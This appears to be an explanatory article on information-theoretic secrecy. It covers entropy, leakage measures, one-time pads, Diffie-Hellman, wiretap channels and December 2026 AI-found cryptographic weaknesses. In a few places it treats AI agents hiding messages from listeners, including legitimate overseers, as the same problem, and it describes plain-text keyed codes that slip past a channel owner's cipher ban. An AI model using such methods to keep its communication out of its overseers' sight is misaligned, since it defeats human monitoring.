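# Limits on informing allies while an adversary listens

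## Informing an ally while a rival listens

Information-theoretic secrecy is the study of how much an eavesdropper must learn when a sender informs an ally within its hearing. The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the subject in 1949 with *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He started from the idea that intercepting a message changes the probabilities an enemy assigns to the possible secrets, and that this change can be calculated. Researchers have since applied the theory to wireless networks, data privacy and, recently, AI agents, which often share a conversation with parties whose aims differ from their own. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) studies agents that must reveal enough for their partners to recognise them but conceal enough to keep an opponent uncertain. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) scores language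 models on how well they balance the two.

Most of the difficulty appears in a small example. A cache of supplies is at one of four equally likely sites, and a sender who knows which one wants an ally to go there. Sites 1 and 2 are on the north bank of a river, and sites 3 and 4 are on the south bank. Sites 1 and 3 are upstream, and sites 2 and 4 are downstream. The sender can reach the ally only by open radio, and an eavesdropper hears every message.

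The eavesdropper can listen to messages but cannot block, alter or forge them. Messages are authenticated, so the ally knows they come from the sender. The eavesdropper knows the strategy, meaning the rule by which the sender turns a site into words and the ally turns words into a journey. It lacks only the site and whatever else the sender and ally hold privately. Shannon defended the assumption that the eavesdropper knows the strategy as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, since a system in use will eventually become known. If the eavesdropper is unsure which of several systems is in use, one can treat the choice as part of the key. The same mathematics applies whether the listener is hostile or a legitimate overseer.

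### Measuring what a listener learns

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. For a secret X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Each of the four sites has probability 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, so H(X) = 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the site.

Now let M be the message, and suppose the sender only ever names the bank. After "north bank" two sites remain, each with probability 1/2, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The symbol for this remaining uncertainty is H(X|M), and Shannon's word for it, when the uncertain party is the eavesdropper, is equivocation. Mutual information is the drop:

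I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A message that names the site carries 2 bits and leaves an equivocation of 0, while a blank message carries no information and leaves the equivocation at 2. Zero mutual information is perfect secrecy, which means the eavesdropper's best attack is to guess from the odds it started with (Bloch, Günlü and colleagues, 2021, *An Overview of Information-Theoretic Security and Privacy*).

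Side information is anything a party knows, apart from the messages, that bears on the secret or on how to read the messages. Conditional mutual information measures what a message adds to it. If the ally holds side information Y,

I(X;M|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|M,Y).

Suppose a scout has told the ally whether the cache is upstream or downstream. A message naming the bank then reduces the ally's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the ally knows where the cache is. The eavesdropper hears the same message but lacks the scout's report, so two sites remain possible. If the scout had reported the bank instead, the ally would have learned nothing from the message.

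Side information about how to read the message can matter even more. Suppose the sender and the ally privately toss a coin beforehand and agree that heads swaps the meanings of "north" and "south". Either word is then equally likely whatever the site, so I(X;M) = 0 for the eavesdropper. The ally knows how the coin landed, so for the ally I(X;M|Y) = 1.

### Bits, guesses and damage

Leakage in bits is the most common measure, but it can mislead. Under the bank strategy, the sender always names the correct bank. Under the coin strategy, the sender tosses a fair coin, names the exact site on heads and sends a blank on tails. Both leak 1 bit on average, but they differ in how useful they are to an eavesdropper that wants to act on what it hears.

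| What the eavesdropper gets | Blank message | Bank strategy | Coin strategy | Site always named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits learned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of guessing the site | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1 |
| Payoff from a raid (+1 right site, −1 wrong site, 0 for staying home) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of cutting the bridge to the correct bank | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

Which strategy is safer depends on what the eavesdropper wants, so counting bits is not enough to decide between them. A raider gains nothing from the bank strategy, because an even chance of success only just offsets the risk of failure, but an eavesdropper that wants to cut a bridge gets the full benefit.

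One system can leak fewer bits than another and still make a secret much easier to guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which the secret is a number made of 64 random bits. One system publishes the whole number if it is a multiple of eight and a fixed symbol otherwise. It leaks about 8.17 bits, and an eavesdropper can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight. Another system always publishes the first nine bits. It leaks 9 bits, but the chance of a correct guess is 1 in 2⁵⁵.

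Damage is the most general of the three measures. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe it with a gain function, a table of what the eavesdropper gains from each action for each value of the secret. The raid and the bridge can each be described by such a table. Leakage is the rise in the eavesdropper's best expected gain, measured as a ratio or a difference. The choice matters because a chance of success that rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ has grown by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ but is still negligible. Schieler and Cuff (2013), in *Rate-Distortion Theory for Secrecy Systems*, use a payoff that depends jointly on the secret, the ally's action and the eavesdropper's action. The sender and the ally try to raise this payoff, and the eavesdropper tries to lower it.

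A badly chosen measure of damage is no safer than a count of bits. In an example from Schieler and Cuff, the sender has a long string of random binary digits and shares a single random bit with the ally. The sender flips every digit before transmitting if the bit is 1 and flips none if it is 0. An eavesdropper guessing digit by digit gets half of them wrong on average, the same as if it had heard nothing. But it knows the string is one of only two candidates, so learning one true digit from another source would reveal the rest.

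A sender that doesn't know what the eavesdropper wants can plan for the worst case. Maximal leakage, a measure proposed by Issa and colleagues, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the message can multiply the chance of guessing any function of the secret. For discrete secrets, it can be computed by finding each possible message's highest probability under any value of the secret, adding these probabilities, and taking the logarithm. The bank strategy has two messages, each sent with certainty for some site, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The coin strategy has four site names and a blank, each with a highest probability of 1/2, which gives log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. Under the coin strategy, no eavesdropper can multiply its chance of guessing right by more than 2.5, whether it wants the site, the bank or anything else about the cache.

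### The imitation argument

A sender cannot give an ally any edge over an eavesdropper who hears exactly what the ally hears and knows at least as much. The general proof takes only a few lines. Shannon noted the simplest case, in which a cipher has only one possible key and provides no secrecy because the intended reader and the codebreaker have the same information.

Let Y be the ally's side information and Z the eavesdropper's, and assume that the eavesdropper can work out Y from Z. For any goal, let u(X, a) be the payoff when the secret is X and whoever pursues the goal takes action a. The ally uses some rule d to choose the action d(M, Y).

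1. The eavesdropper hears M.
2. It works out Y from Z.
3. It knows the strategy, so it can apply d to M and Y and arrive at the ally's action. If d involves chance, it makes its own random draw with the same odds.
4. Its expected payoff therefore equals the ally's. Since imitation is only one of the rules open to it, its best rule does at least as well.

In the example, if the ally can find the cache with certainty, so can the eavesdropper. If the ally has a 5/8 chance, the eavesdropper has at least a 5/8 chance. If the two start with the same side information, they gain the same amount of information from the message, I(X;M|Y). If the eavesdropper starts out knowing more, it may gain fewer new bits from the message, but it still ends up with at least as good a chance as the ally.

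The eavesdropper can do at least as well as the ally at any goal, even without knowing Y, if it can process its own observations, adding noise if necessary, into a stand-in that has the same statistical relation to the secret as the ally's observations. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, call such processing garbling. They also restate the converse, a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If no garbling of the eavesdropper's observations reproduces the ally's, then the ally does strictly better at some goal, though that goal may not be the one the sender cares about. An eavesdropper can also have fewer bits of Shannon information about the secret than the ally and still do better at its own goal. Rauh and colleagues construct two observations of one secret and a decision problem in which the observation that carries more bits earns an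 expected 3/8, while the one that carries fewer earns 1/2.

The sender and the ally cannot use the open channel to agree on a code that is secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. This holds even if both toss private coins and take turns speaking for as long as they like. If the ally began with nothing private except its coins, then, given the full transcript, those coins carry no further information about the site. The eavesdropper can draw a fresh set of coins from among those that fit the transcript and play the ally's part from there. It follows, as *Information-theoretically Secure Key Agreement over Partially Corrupted Channels* (2016) states, that authenticated public messages cannot produce a secret key without shared randomness at the outset. However, finding coins that fit may take longer than any computer has, and computational secrecy, including all public-key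 encryption, relies on that difficulty.

An eavesdropper's ability to imitate also matters when messages are not authenticated and it can intercept, modify and falsify them. *On the Simulatability Condition in Key Generation Over a Non-authenticated Public Channel* (2014) considers a sender and an ally who hold correlated data and try to distil a key from it by public discussion. It reports that they get no key at all if the eavesdropper can use its own data to simulate theirs, but can otherwise make key as fast as they could against a passive listener.

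### Reveal or conceal

A sender with no advantage over the eavesdropper can still decide how much to tell both the ally and the eavesdropper. The crudest way is a reveal-or-conceal strategy, in which the sender states the secret openly, says nothing about it, or picks at random between the two. The sender names the site with probability q and otherwise sends a blank. The coin strategy has q = 1/2.

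The eavesdropper can always tell a site name from a blank, so its average leakage is a weighted average of the two cases:

L = q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q bits.

The ally goes to the right site if it hears the name, and otherwise guesses with a 1/4 chance:

P = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/4 = 1/4 + 3q/4.

Substituting q = L/2 gives P = 1/4 + 3L/8. Plotted against leakage, the ally's chance is a straight line from (0, 1/4), where the sender never speaks, to (2, 1), where it always speaks. Shannon proved the general result behind this line, that if a sender picks at random among several secrecy systems, the equivocation is at least the weighted average of their equivocations, and equals it when their outputs never overlap. Expected damage also lies on a straight line, because the outputs here never overlap and the eavesdropper can choose its best action separately for each case.

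The random choice must not depend on the secret. If a sender stays silent only when the cache is at site 4, its silence reveals the location. Smith's 64-bit example contains a milder case. Publishing the number at random one time in eight would leak exactly 8 bits, but publishing it only when it is a multiple of eight leaks 8.17. The extra 0.17 bits leak because the fixed symbol, sent otherwise, rules out the multiples of eight.

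If the sender values the ally's success at 1 and each leaked bit at −c, its net value is 1/4 + q(3/4 − 2c). This is linear in q, so the sender should always reveal if c is below 3/8 and never reveal if c is above it. Randomising is useful mainly when leakage is capped. For example, a sender that may leak at most half a bit on average sets q = 1/4 and gives the ally a 7/16 chance. When leakage is measured in bits, other strategies can give the ally a better chance for the same leakage, for instance by sending a random site name instead of the blank. No strategy can do this if leakage is measured by the eavesdropper's own chance of reaching the cache and the eavesdropper knows as much as the ally, because it can copy whatever the ally does.

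To separate the two chances, the sender needs something that keeps the eavesdropper from imitating the ally. The sender may share a secret key with the ally, like the private coin that swaps "north" and "south", though Shannon proved that hiding a message perfectly takes at least as many bits of key as the message has of information. The sender may also have a better channel to the ally, so that the eavesdropper receives a noisier signal. *The Secrecy Capacity of Cost-Constrained Wiretap Channels* (2020) derives that the secrecy capacity is zero if the eavesdropper's channel is the less noisy one. Or the sender and the ally may hold correlated private knowledge, such as separate observations of the same event, from which they can make a key without having to deliver it.

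## Secret keys shared in advance

A secret key stops the eavesdropper from imitating the ally, because the ally now interprets messages using an input that the eavesdropper lacks. The private coin flip that decides whether to swap "north" and "south" is a one-bit key, and it hides one bit of information, which bank the cache is on. Two coin flips are enough to hide the cache's full location.

### The one-time pad

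Write each site as two binary digits, the first for the bank (0 north, 1 south) and the second for the position along the river (0 upstream, 1 downstream). Site 1 is then 00, site 2 is 01, site 3 is 10 and site 4 is 11. The one-time pad works like this:

1. The sender and the ally meet in private and toss two fair coins. The result, say 11, is the key K.
2. Later, the sender learns that the cache is at site 3, or 10.
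3. It adds the key to the secret digit by digit, without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. This gives 10 + 11 = 01, and the sender broadcasts 01.
4. The ally adds the key to what it hears. Adding the same digit twice cancels out, so 01 + 11 = 10, which is site 3.
5. Both destroy the key and never use it again.

The eavesdropper hears 01 and knows the procedure. But for every site there is exactly one key that would have produced 01.

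| Site | Key that turns it into 01 | Probability of that key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (00) | 01 | 1/4 |
| 2 (01) | 00 | 1/4 |
| 3 (10) | 11 | 1/4 |
| 4 (11) | 10 | 1/4 |

The chance of hearing 01 is therefore 1/4 whatever the site. By Bayes' rule,

P(site | 01) = P(site) × 1/4 ÷ 1/4 = P(site),

and the same holds for the other three possible messages. The sites need not be equally likely: an eavesdropper that was 70% sure of site 1 beforehand is still 70% sure of it afterwards. Leakage, I(X;M), is zero, while the ally gains I(X;M|K) = 2 bits. Computing power makes no difference either. An eavesdropper that tries all four keys gets all four sites, with nothing to tell it which is right.

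If the sender and the ally can meet in private before there is anything to tell, they can share a key then and use it later to send a message by radio. In Shannon's model, the key goes ahead by a route the enemy cannot intercept, such as a messenger, and the enciphered message follows by a route the enemy may well intercept, such as radio. The pad hides what the message means, but not the fact that the sender has sent it.

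### How much key secrecy takes

Shannon showed that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible secrets. After the eavesdropper hears a transmission such as 01, every site must still be possible, so each site needs at least one key that turns it into 01. No key can turn two sites into 01, because an ally holding that key could not tell them apart. Four sites therefore need at least four keys.

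A version in terms of entropy also covers keys that are not equally likely and senders that add random choices of their own. Suppose the ally can always work out the secret from the message and the key, so that H(X|M,K) = 0. Then

H(X|M) ≤ H(X,K|M) = H(K|M) + H(X|M,K) = H(K|M) ≤ H(K).

The first step holds because the uncertainty about two things together is at least as great as the uncertainty about either one. The next step splits the joint uncertainty into the uncertainty about the key and the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the key is known, which is zero. The last step holds because hearing a message cannot, on average, make the eavesdropper less certain of the key.

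The eavesdropper's equivocation is therefore never more than H(K). Perfect secrecy means that the equivocation equals H(X), so it requires H(K) ≥ H(X). When the key is shorter than that, some leakage is unavoidable:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) ≥ H(X) − H(K).

A sender may also choose to tell the ally only part of the secret. As long as the key is independent of the secret,

I(X;M|K) ≤ I(X;M) + H(K).

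The left side is everything that the message and the key together reveal about the secret, since the key alone reveals nothing. The message alone reveals I(X;M), and the key can add at most H(K). So the ally can learn at most H(K) bits more than the eavesdropper.

The requirement applies to the key's entropy, not its length. If a program expands a random 128-bit seed into a million digits of key, H(K) is still at most 128 bits. For two parties who keep communicating, Shannon stated the requirement as a rate. They need fresh key at least as fast as they produce information to hide.

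### Short keys and reused keys

With a 1-bit key and the 2-bit location of the cache, the sender must leak at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit. It can leak only that much by encrypting the bank and stating the position along the river openly, or by encrypting the position and stating the bank. It can also use the key bit to decide whether to flip both digits, as in Schieler and Cuff's example, so an eavesdropper who hears 01 knows only that the site is 01 or 10.

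The best use of a short key depends on what the eavesdropper wants and what else it may find out. All three methods raise the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the site from 1/4 to 1/2. But if it wants to cut the bridge to the correct bank, it succeeds every time when the sender has encrypted only the position, and half the time under the other two methods. Flipping both digits stops working once the eavesdropper learns one of them from another source.

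Reusing a pad amounts to having a short key. Suppose the sender uses the key 11 again for a second cache, which is at site 1. The first message was 01 and the second is 00 + 11 = 11. When the eavesdropper adds the two messages, the key cancels, leaving 01 + 11 = 10, which is the sum of the two locations. This tells the eavesdropper that the caches are on opposite banks and at the same position along the river. Only 4 of the 16 possible pairs of sites remain, so two bits have leaked, the minimum when a 2-bit key protects a 4-bit secret.

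Each cache taken alone is still equally likely to be at any of the four sites. But once the eavesdropper sees the ally walk to site 3, it adds 10 to the first message, 01, to get the key, 11, and then reads the second message. If the sender had used a fresh key for the second cache, following the ally to the first would have revealed only a key that nobody would use again.

Each reuse of a key leaks more information. A sender that uses one 2-bit key for the locations of 100 caches leaks 198 of the 200 bits, and an adversary who confirms a single location learns the remaining 2.

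If messages are in ordinary language, an eavesdropper can test keys without a confirmed location. Most strings of letters are not sensible English, so most wrong keys turn an intercepted message into gibberish and the eavesdropper can discard them. Shannon estimated that the key becomes essentially unique after about H(K)/D letters, where H(K) is the key's entropy and D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how much less information each letter carries than a random letter would. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout, has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. Shannon estimated that only one solution remains after roughly 30 letters. With 15 letters there are usually many plausible solutions, and with 50 there is usually one.

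### Agreeing on a key in public

Two systems can both have a unique solution and still differ enormously in the work it takes to find it. Shannon called the study of this work practical secrecy. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman used such a difference to let two parties with no shared secret agree on a key over an open channel. Their method needs a prime number p and a base g, which everyone may know. With tiny numbers, p = 11 and g = 2, it runs as follows:

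1. The sender privately picks an exponent, say 4, and broadcasts 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11.
2. The ally privately picks 7 and broadcasts 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 7.
3. The sender raises the ally's number to its own exponent: 7⁴ = 2401, which leaves 3.
4. The ally raises the sender's number to its own exponent: 5⁷ = 78,125, which also leaves 3.

Both now hold the key 3, because each has computed the remainder of 2 to the power 4 × 7. The eavesdropper has heard only 5 and 7. It can recover the sender's exponent by trying 2¹, 2², 2³ and 2⁴ until it gets a remainder of 5, and then compute the key as the sender did. With a prime several hundred digits long, there are too many exponents to try, so security depends on there being no good enough shortcut.

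The two broadcast numbers completely determine the key, so the eavesdropper's equivocation about it is zero from the start, and only the difficulty of calculating it protects it. The two parties then usually use a key of 128 or 256 bits to encrypt messages of any length with a cipher such as AES, the standard for shared-key encryption. This encryption also relies on computational difficulty. Almost all of a long message leaks in Shannon's sense, but nobody has published a practical way to extract it.

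This is how agents that have never met can talk privately in practice. It depends on several things:

- **The mathematical problem has to be hard.** For many public-key schemes, as Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. How hard that problem is remains an open question.
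- **The eavesdropper's machines have to be limited.** A large enough quantum computer could recover the exponents in Diffie and Hellman's exchange with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994.
- **The messages have to be authentic.** An attacker able to replace messages could agree on one key with the sender and another with the ally, then read everything as it passed between them. The digital signatures that usually prevent this rest on hard mathematical problems too.
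- **The exponents have to be random and stay private.** Guessable exponents or a compromised device give the key away without any advance in mathematics.

### The state of computational secrecy in December 2026

By early December 2026, AI systems had found weaknesses in some of the public-key cryptography that protects the internet, but no published attack came close to breaking the newer standards replacing it. Two sets of discoveries became public within a week of each other and are easy to confuse.

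The first set concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a large system of equations, each slightly wrong. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret with school algebra, but with them the problem appears to be hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, based two of its "post-quantum" standards on this idea: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose equations follow a repeating pattern that makes the keys smaller.

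On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The main result is that the number of steps in the attack has the same type of growth as n^(log₂ n), where n is the size of each structured block. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ for an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

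The constants matter a great deal. The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic two weeks earlier. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes only 2¹²⁸ steps. The new attack is also much slower than previously known attacks, which were already far from practical.

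To reach higher security levels, the two standards keep n at 256 and increase the number of blocks, known as the rank. This also weakens the attack, because the computation it needs rises very steeply with rank. This changed how the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson saw the result. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers, but saw no imminent danger. In an update reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with rank.

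Anthropic reported no faster attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen their theoretical foundation. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which take slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

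Experts differ somewhat on how much confidence the structured standards still deserve. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic was more guarded, lowering its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It still recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far fewer resources.

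CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. If two parties agree on two keys, each by a different method, and add them digit by digit, the sum still looks random to an eavesdropper that has broken only one method. The key it doesn't know masks the one it does, as in a one-time pad.

The second set of discoveries is more serious for systems already in use, and its details are secret. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses are unrelated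 to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Neither company named the affected systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, tried to infer them from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) advice to operators. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. A compact version of Diffie and Hellman's exchange, common on the web, uses these curves. Hurst drew less confident conclusions from the same advice because the larger curves and longer keys it permits were already in the NSA's earlier guidance. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a second-hand report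 that one 256-bit curve, P-256, had been "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. This evidence doesn't settle which systems are weak, but it is reason enough not to rely on elliptic curves alone.

Encryption with a key both sides already hold has fared better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on a reduced version of AES, but the attack does not break the full cipher. Two agents that share even a short key can therefore still protect long conversations without public-key methods.

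ML-KEM is the obvious choice for agents that share no secret in advance. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists most web servers and browsers, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage, among the systems that support or use it. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried switch is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is.

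### When Shannon's bound still matters

Most agents can use computational secrecy and ignore Shannon's bound, but the bound matters when the eavesdropper may be much stronger than the published state of the art. A sender cannot observe what an eavesdropper can compute. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, the weaknesses announced in December 2026 had always existed, so anyone who found them earlier could have used them without the sender noticing. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. To be safe against an eavesdropper of unknown strength, a sender has to treat anything it protects with a public-key exchange as if it had sent it unencrypted.

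Agents that must speak in plain language face the bound for a different reason. The owner of a channel may block anything that looks like a cipher, or the rules of a game may forbid it. The agents then cannot exchange long random-looking numbers unless they hide them in innocent text, a problem Shannon set aside as mainly psychological. They can still use a key agreed at an earlier private meeting, such as a coin flip that decides whether "north" and "south" swap meanings, because "the cache is on the north bank" is an ordinary sentence either way. The imitation argument still applies to agents without such a key.

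The other difficulty is that an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA warns, in a passage that Valsorda quotes, that adversaries are already doing this. Moving to a better system protects only the messages sent afterward, not those already recorded. A sender whose message must stay secret until 2056 is therefore betting that thirty years of advances in mathematics and engineering, including any that AI systems contribute, will not break the encryption.

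A one-time pad avoids that bet, because an adversary who records a message can't read it while the key stays secret, or ever if both sides destroy the key. The amount of key needed for text is manageable. At six bytes a word, one terabyte of random key would cover about 170 billion words, enough for an agent to send 100 words a minute for more than 3,000 years. Getting the same terabyte to both agents privately before they need it is harder, although agents that have observed the same events can sometimes make a key from what they already know.

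## Secrecy from the eavesdropper's worse reception

A sender who shares no key with an ally can keep a message secret if the eavesdropper receives the sender's signal less clearly than the ally does. This is common in radio, where the ally may be closer or have a better antenna. Wyner (1975) proved in *The Wire-Tap Channel* that a sender can use this difference to achieve information-theoretic secrecy, even when the eavesdropper knows the code. Engineers now call this setting the wiretap channel.

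### Hiding one bit in a parity

Wyner began with an ally that reads every binary digit correctly and an eavesdropper that misreads each digit independently with probability p. Let p be 0.2, and suppose the sender wants to tell the ally which bank the cache is on (0 for north, 1 for south). If the sender transmits that digit once, the eavesdropper is right 80% of the time. Repeating the digit helps the eavesdropper, which is right almost 90% of the time if it takes the majority of three copies.

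The sender does better by hiding the digit in a parity, which is 0 if a string contains an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd. It transmits 00 or 11 at random for north, and 01 or 10 at random for south. The ally reads both digits and knows the parity. The eavesdropper gets the parity wrong when it misreads exactly one digit, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

With n digits, the sender picks at random among all strings of the right parity, and the eavesdropper goes wrong whenever it misreads an odd number of them. To find how often that happens, score each digit +1 if the eavesdropper reads it correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The average score is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Because the misreadings are independent, the product of all n scores averages (1 − 2p)ⁿ. That product is −1 exactly when the number of misreadings is odd, so its average is also 1 − 2P(odd). Therefore

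P(odd) = (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

| Digits sent | Eavesdropper's error rate | Leakage in bits | Secret bits per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.10 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 46.1% | 0.004 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 49.7% | 0.00003 | 1/10 |

With ten digits, the eavesdropper can do little better than guess at random. But the rate is 1/n, so leakage approaches zero only as the rate does too. Wyner showed that a sender can make leakage approach zero while keeping the rate fixed above zero.

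### Many codewords for each secret

The parity scheme spends nearly all of its digits on randomness. A more economical code divides the strings among more secrets. With three digits, the sender can give each of the four sites two strings and choose between them by tossing a coin:

| Site | Strings |
|---|---|
| 1 (north, upstream) | 000 or 111 |
| 2 (north, downstream) | 001 or 110 |
| 3 (south, upstream) | 100 or 011 |
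| 4 (south, downstream) | 010 or 101 |

The ally finds the bank from the parity of the first two digits, and the position along the river from the parity of the last two. The eavesdropper identifies the correct row if it misreads no digits or all three, which happens 52% of the time. It picks each of the other rows 16% of the time. If the sender had transmitted only the site's two digits, the eavesdropper would have been right 64% of the time. Adding the third digit cuts leakage from 0.56 bits to 0.24.

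Wyner's proof uses the same kind of table with much longer strings. As the strings grow, the fraction of the secret that leaks can be made as small as the sender likes, at any rate below

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

the entropy of a single misreading. For p = 0.2 this is 0.72 bits per digit. A thousand digits can therefore hide about 720 bits, while the parity scheme in blocks of ten hides 100.

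The ally's reception is usually noisy too. From here on, X is the symbol the sender transmits, Y is what the ally receives, Z is what the eavesdropper receives, and W is the secret. El Gamal and Kim (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, prove the general result with a method called random binning:

1. The sender and the ally draw up a random list of 2^(n(R+R′)) codewords, each n symbols long. They divide the list into 2^(nR) bins, one for each possible secret, with 2^(nR′) codewords in each. The eavesdropper may have a copy.
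2. The sender picks a codeword at random from the bin that stands for its secret, and transmits it.
3. The ally looks for the one codeword that fits what it received. For large n this almost always succeeds if R + R′ is less than I(X;Y).
4. The eavesdropper finds that about 2^(n(R+R′−I(X;Z))) codewords fit what it received, or about 2^(n(R′−I(X;Z))) in each bin. If R′ is greater than I(X;Z), every bin holds many of them, in roughly equal numbers, so the eavesdropper has almost no reason to prefer one secret to another.

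The sender therefore sets R′ just above I(X;Z), which leaves a rate R just below I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) for the secret. The eavesdropper's channel can carry only I(X;Z) bits per symbol, and the random choice of codeword uses all of them.

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman (1978), in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, explain much the same thing by contradiction. If the bins are just small enough, an eavesdropper that knew the secret could also work out which codeword in the bin the sender had used. So if it could find the secret from its own reception, it would learn the whole codeword. But its channel is too poor to carry the R + R′ bits per symbol that this would require.

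Total leakage depends on whether the bins are slightly below or slightly above the eavesdropper's capacity. Wyner's standard of secrecy requires only that leakage per symbol approach zero, so a code that leaks 1,000 bits over a million symbols can meet it. Cryptographers usually want the total to approach zero, a condition called strong secrecy. *Strong Secrecy from Channel Resolvability* (Bloch and Laneman, 2011) shows that, for some symmetric channels, random codes can reach the best rate with strong secrecy if their bins are just above the eavesdropper's capacity, but not if they are just below it. With the larger bins, every secret produces nearly the same pattern of noise at the eavesdropper's receiver. *Exact Random Coding Secrecy Exponents for the Wiretap Channel* (2016) describes how total leakage then falls exponentially as codewords get longer, though short codewords carry a penalty.

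### The secrecy capacity

Random binning gives the best possible rate when the eavesdropper's channel is degraded, meaning that the eavesdropper receives what the ally receives with further noise added. This is the garbling from the imitation argument with the roles reversed, since now it is the ally that could imitate the eavesdropper. The secrecy capacity is

C_s = max [I(X;Y) − I(X;Z)],

where the maximum is over how often the sender uses each symbol.

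To see why no code can do better, write Xⁿ, Yⁿ and Zⁿ for n symbols in a row. The ally learns essentially all nR bits of the secret and the eavesdropper learns almost none, so, leaving out terms that become negligible,

nR ≤ I(W;Yⁿ) − I(W;Zⁿ) = I(W;Yⁿ|Zⁿ) ≤ I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ|Zⁿ) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ|Zᵢ) = Σ [I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ) − I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ)] ≤ nC_s.

Both equalities hold because Z is a noisier copy of Y, so anyone who has Y learns nothing more from Z. The second inequality holds because the secret affects what the ally receives only through what the sender transmits. The third holds because the noise affects each symbol independently.

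Suppose the ally misreads 5% of binary digits and the eavesdropper misreads 20%. That is statistically the same as an eavesdropper that copies the ally's reception and then misreads one digit in six of the copy. The sender does best by using 0 and 1 equally often, which gives

I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 and I(X;Z) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278.

The secrecy capacity is the difference, about 0.44 bits per digit. With 1,000 digits, the sender could tell the ally about 714 bits if none had to be secret. To keep everything secret, it uses about 278 of those bits to choose the codeword at random, leaving about 436 for the secret, enough for the locations of 218 caches.

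Some channels are not degraded, because each listener picks up things the other misses. Csiszár and Körner (1978) solved the general case:

C_s = max [I(U;Y) − I(U;Z)].

The auxiliary variable U is a symbol that the sender chooses first and then converts, possibly at random, into the transmitted symbol X. The maximum is over the choice of U and the rule for converting U into X. In effect, U lets the sender add noise, which can only reduce what each listener learns but may reduce it more for the eavesdropper than for the ally.

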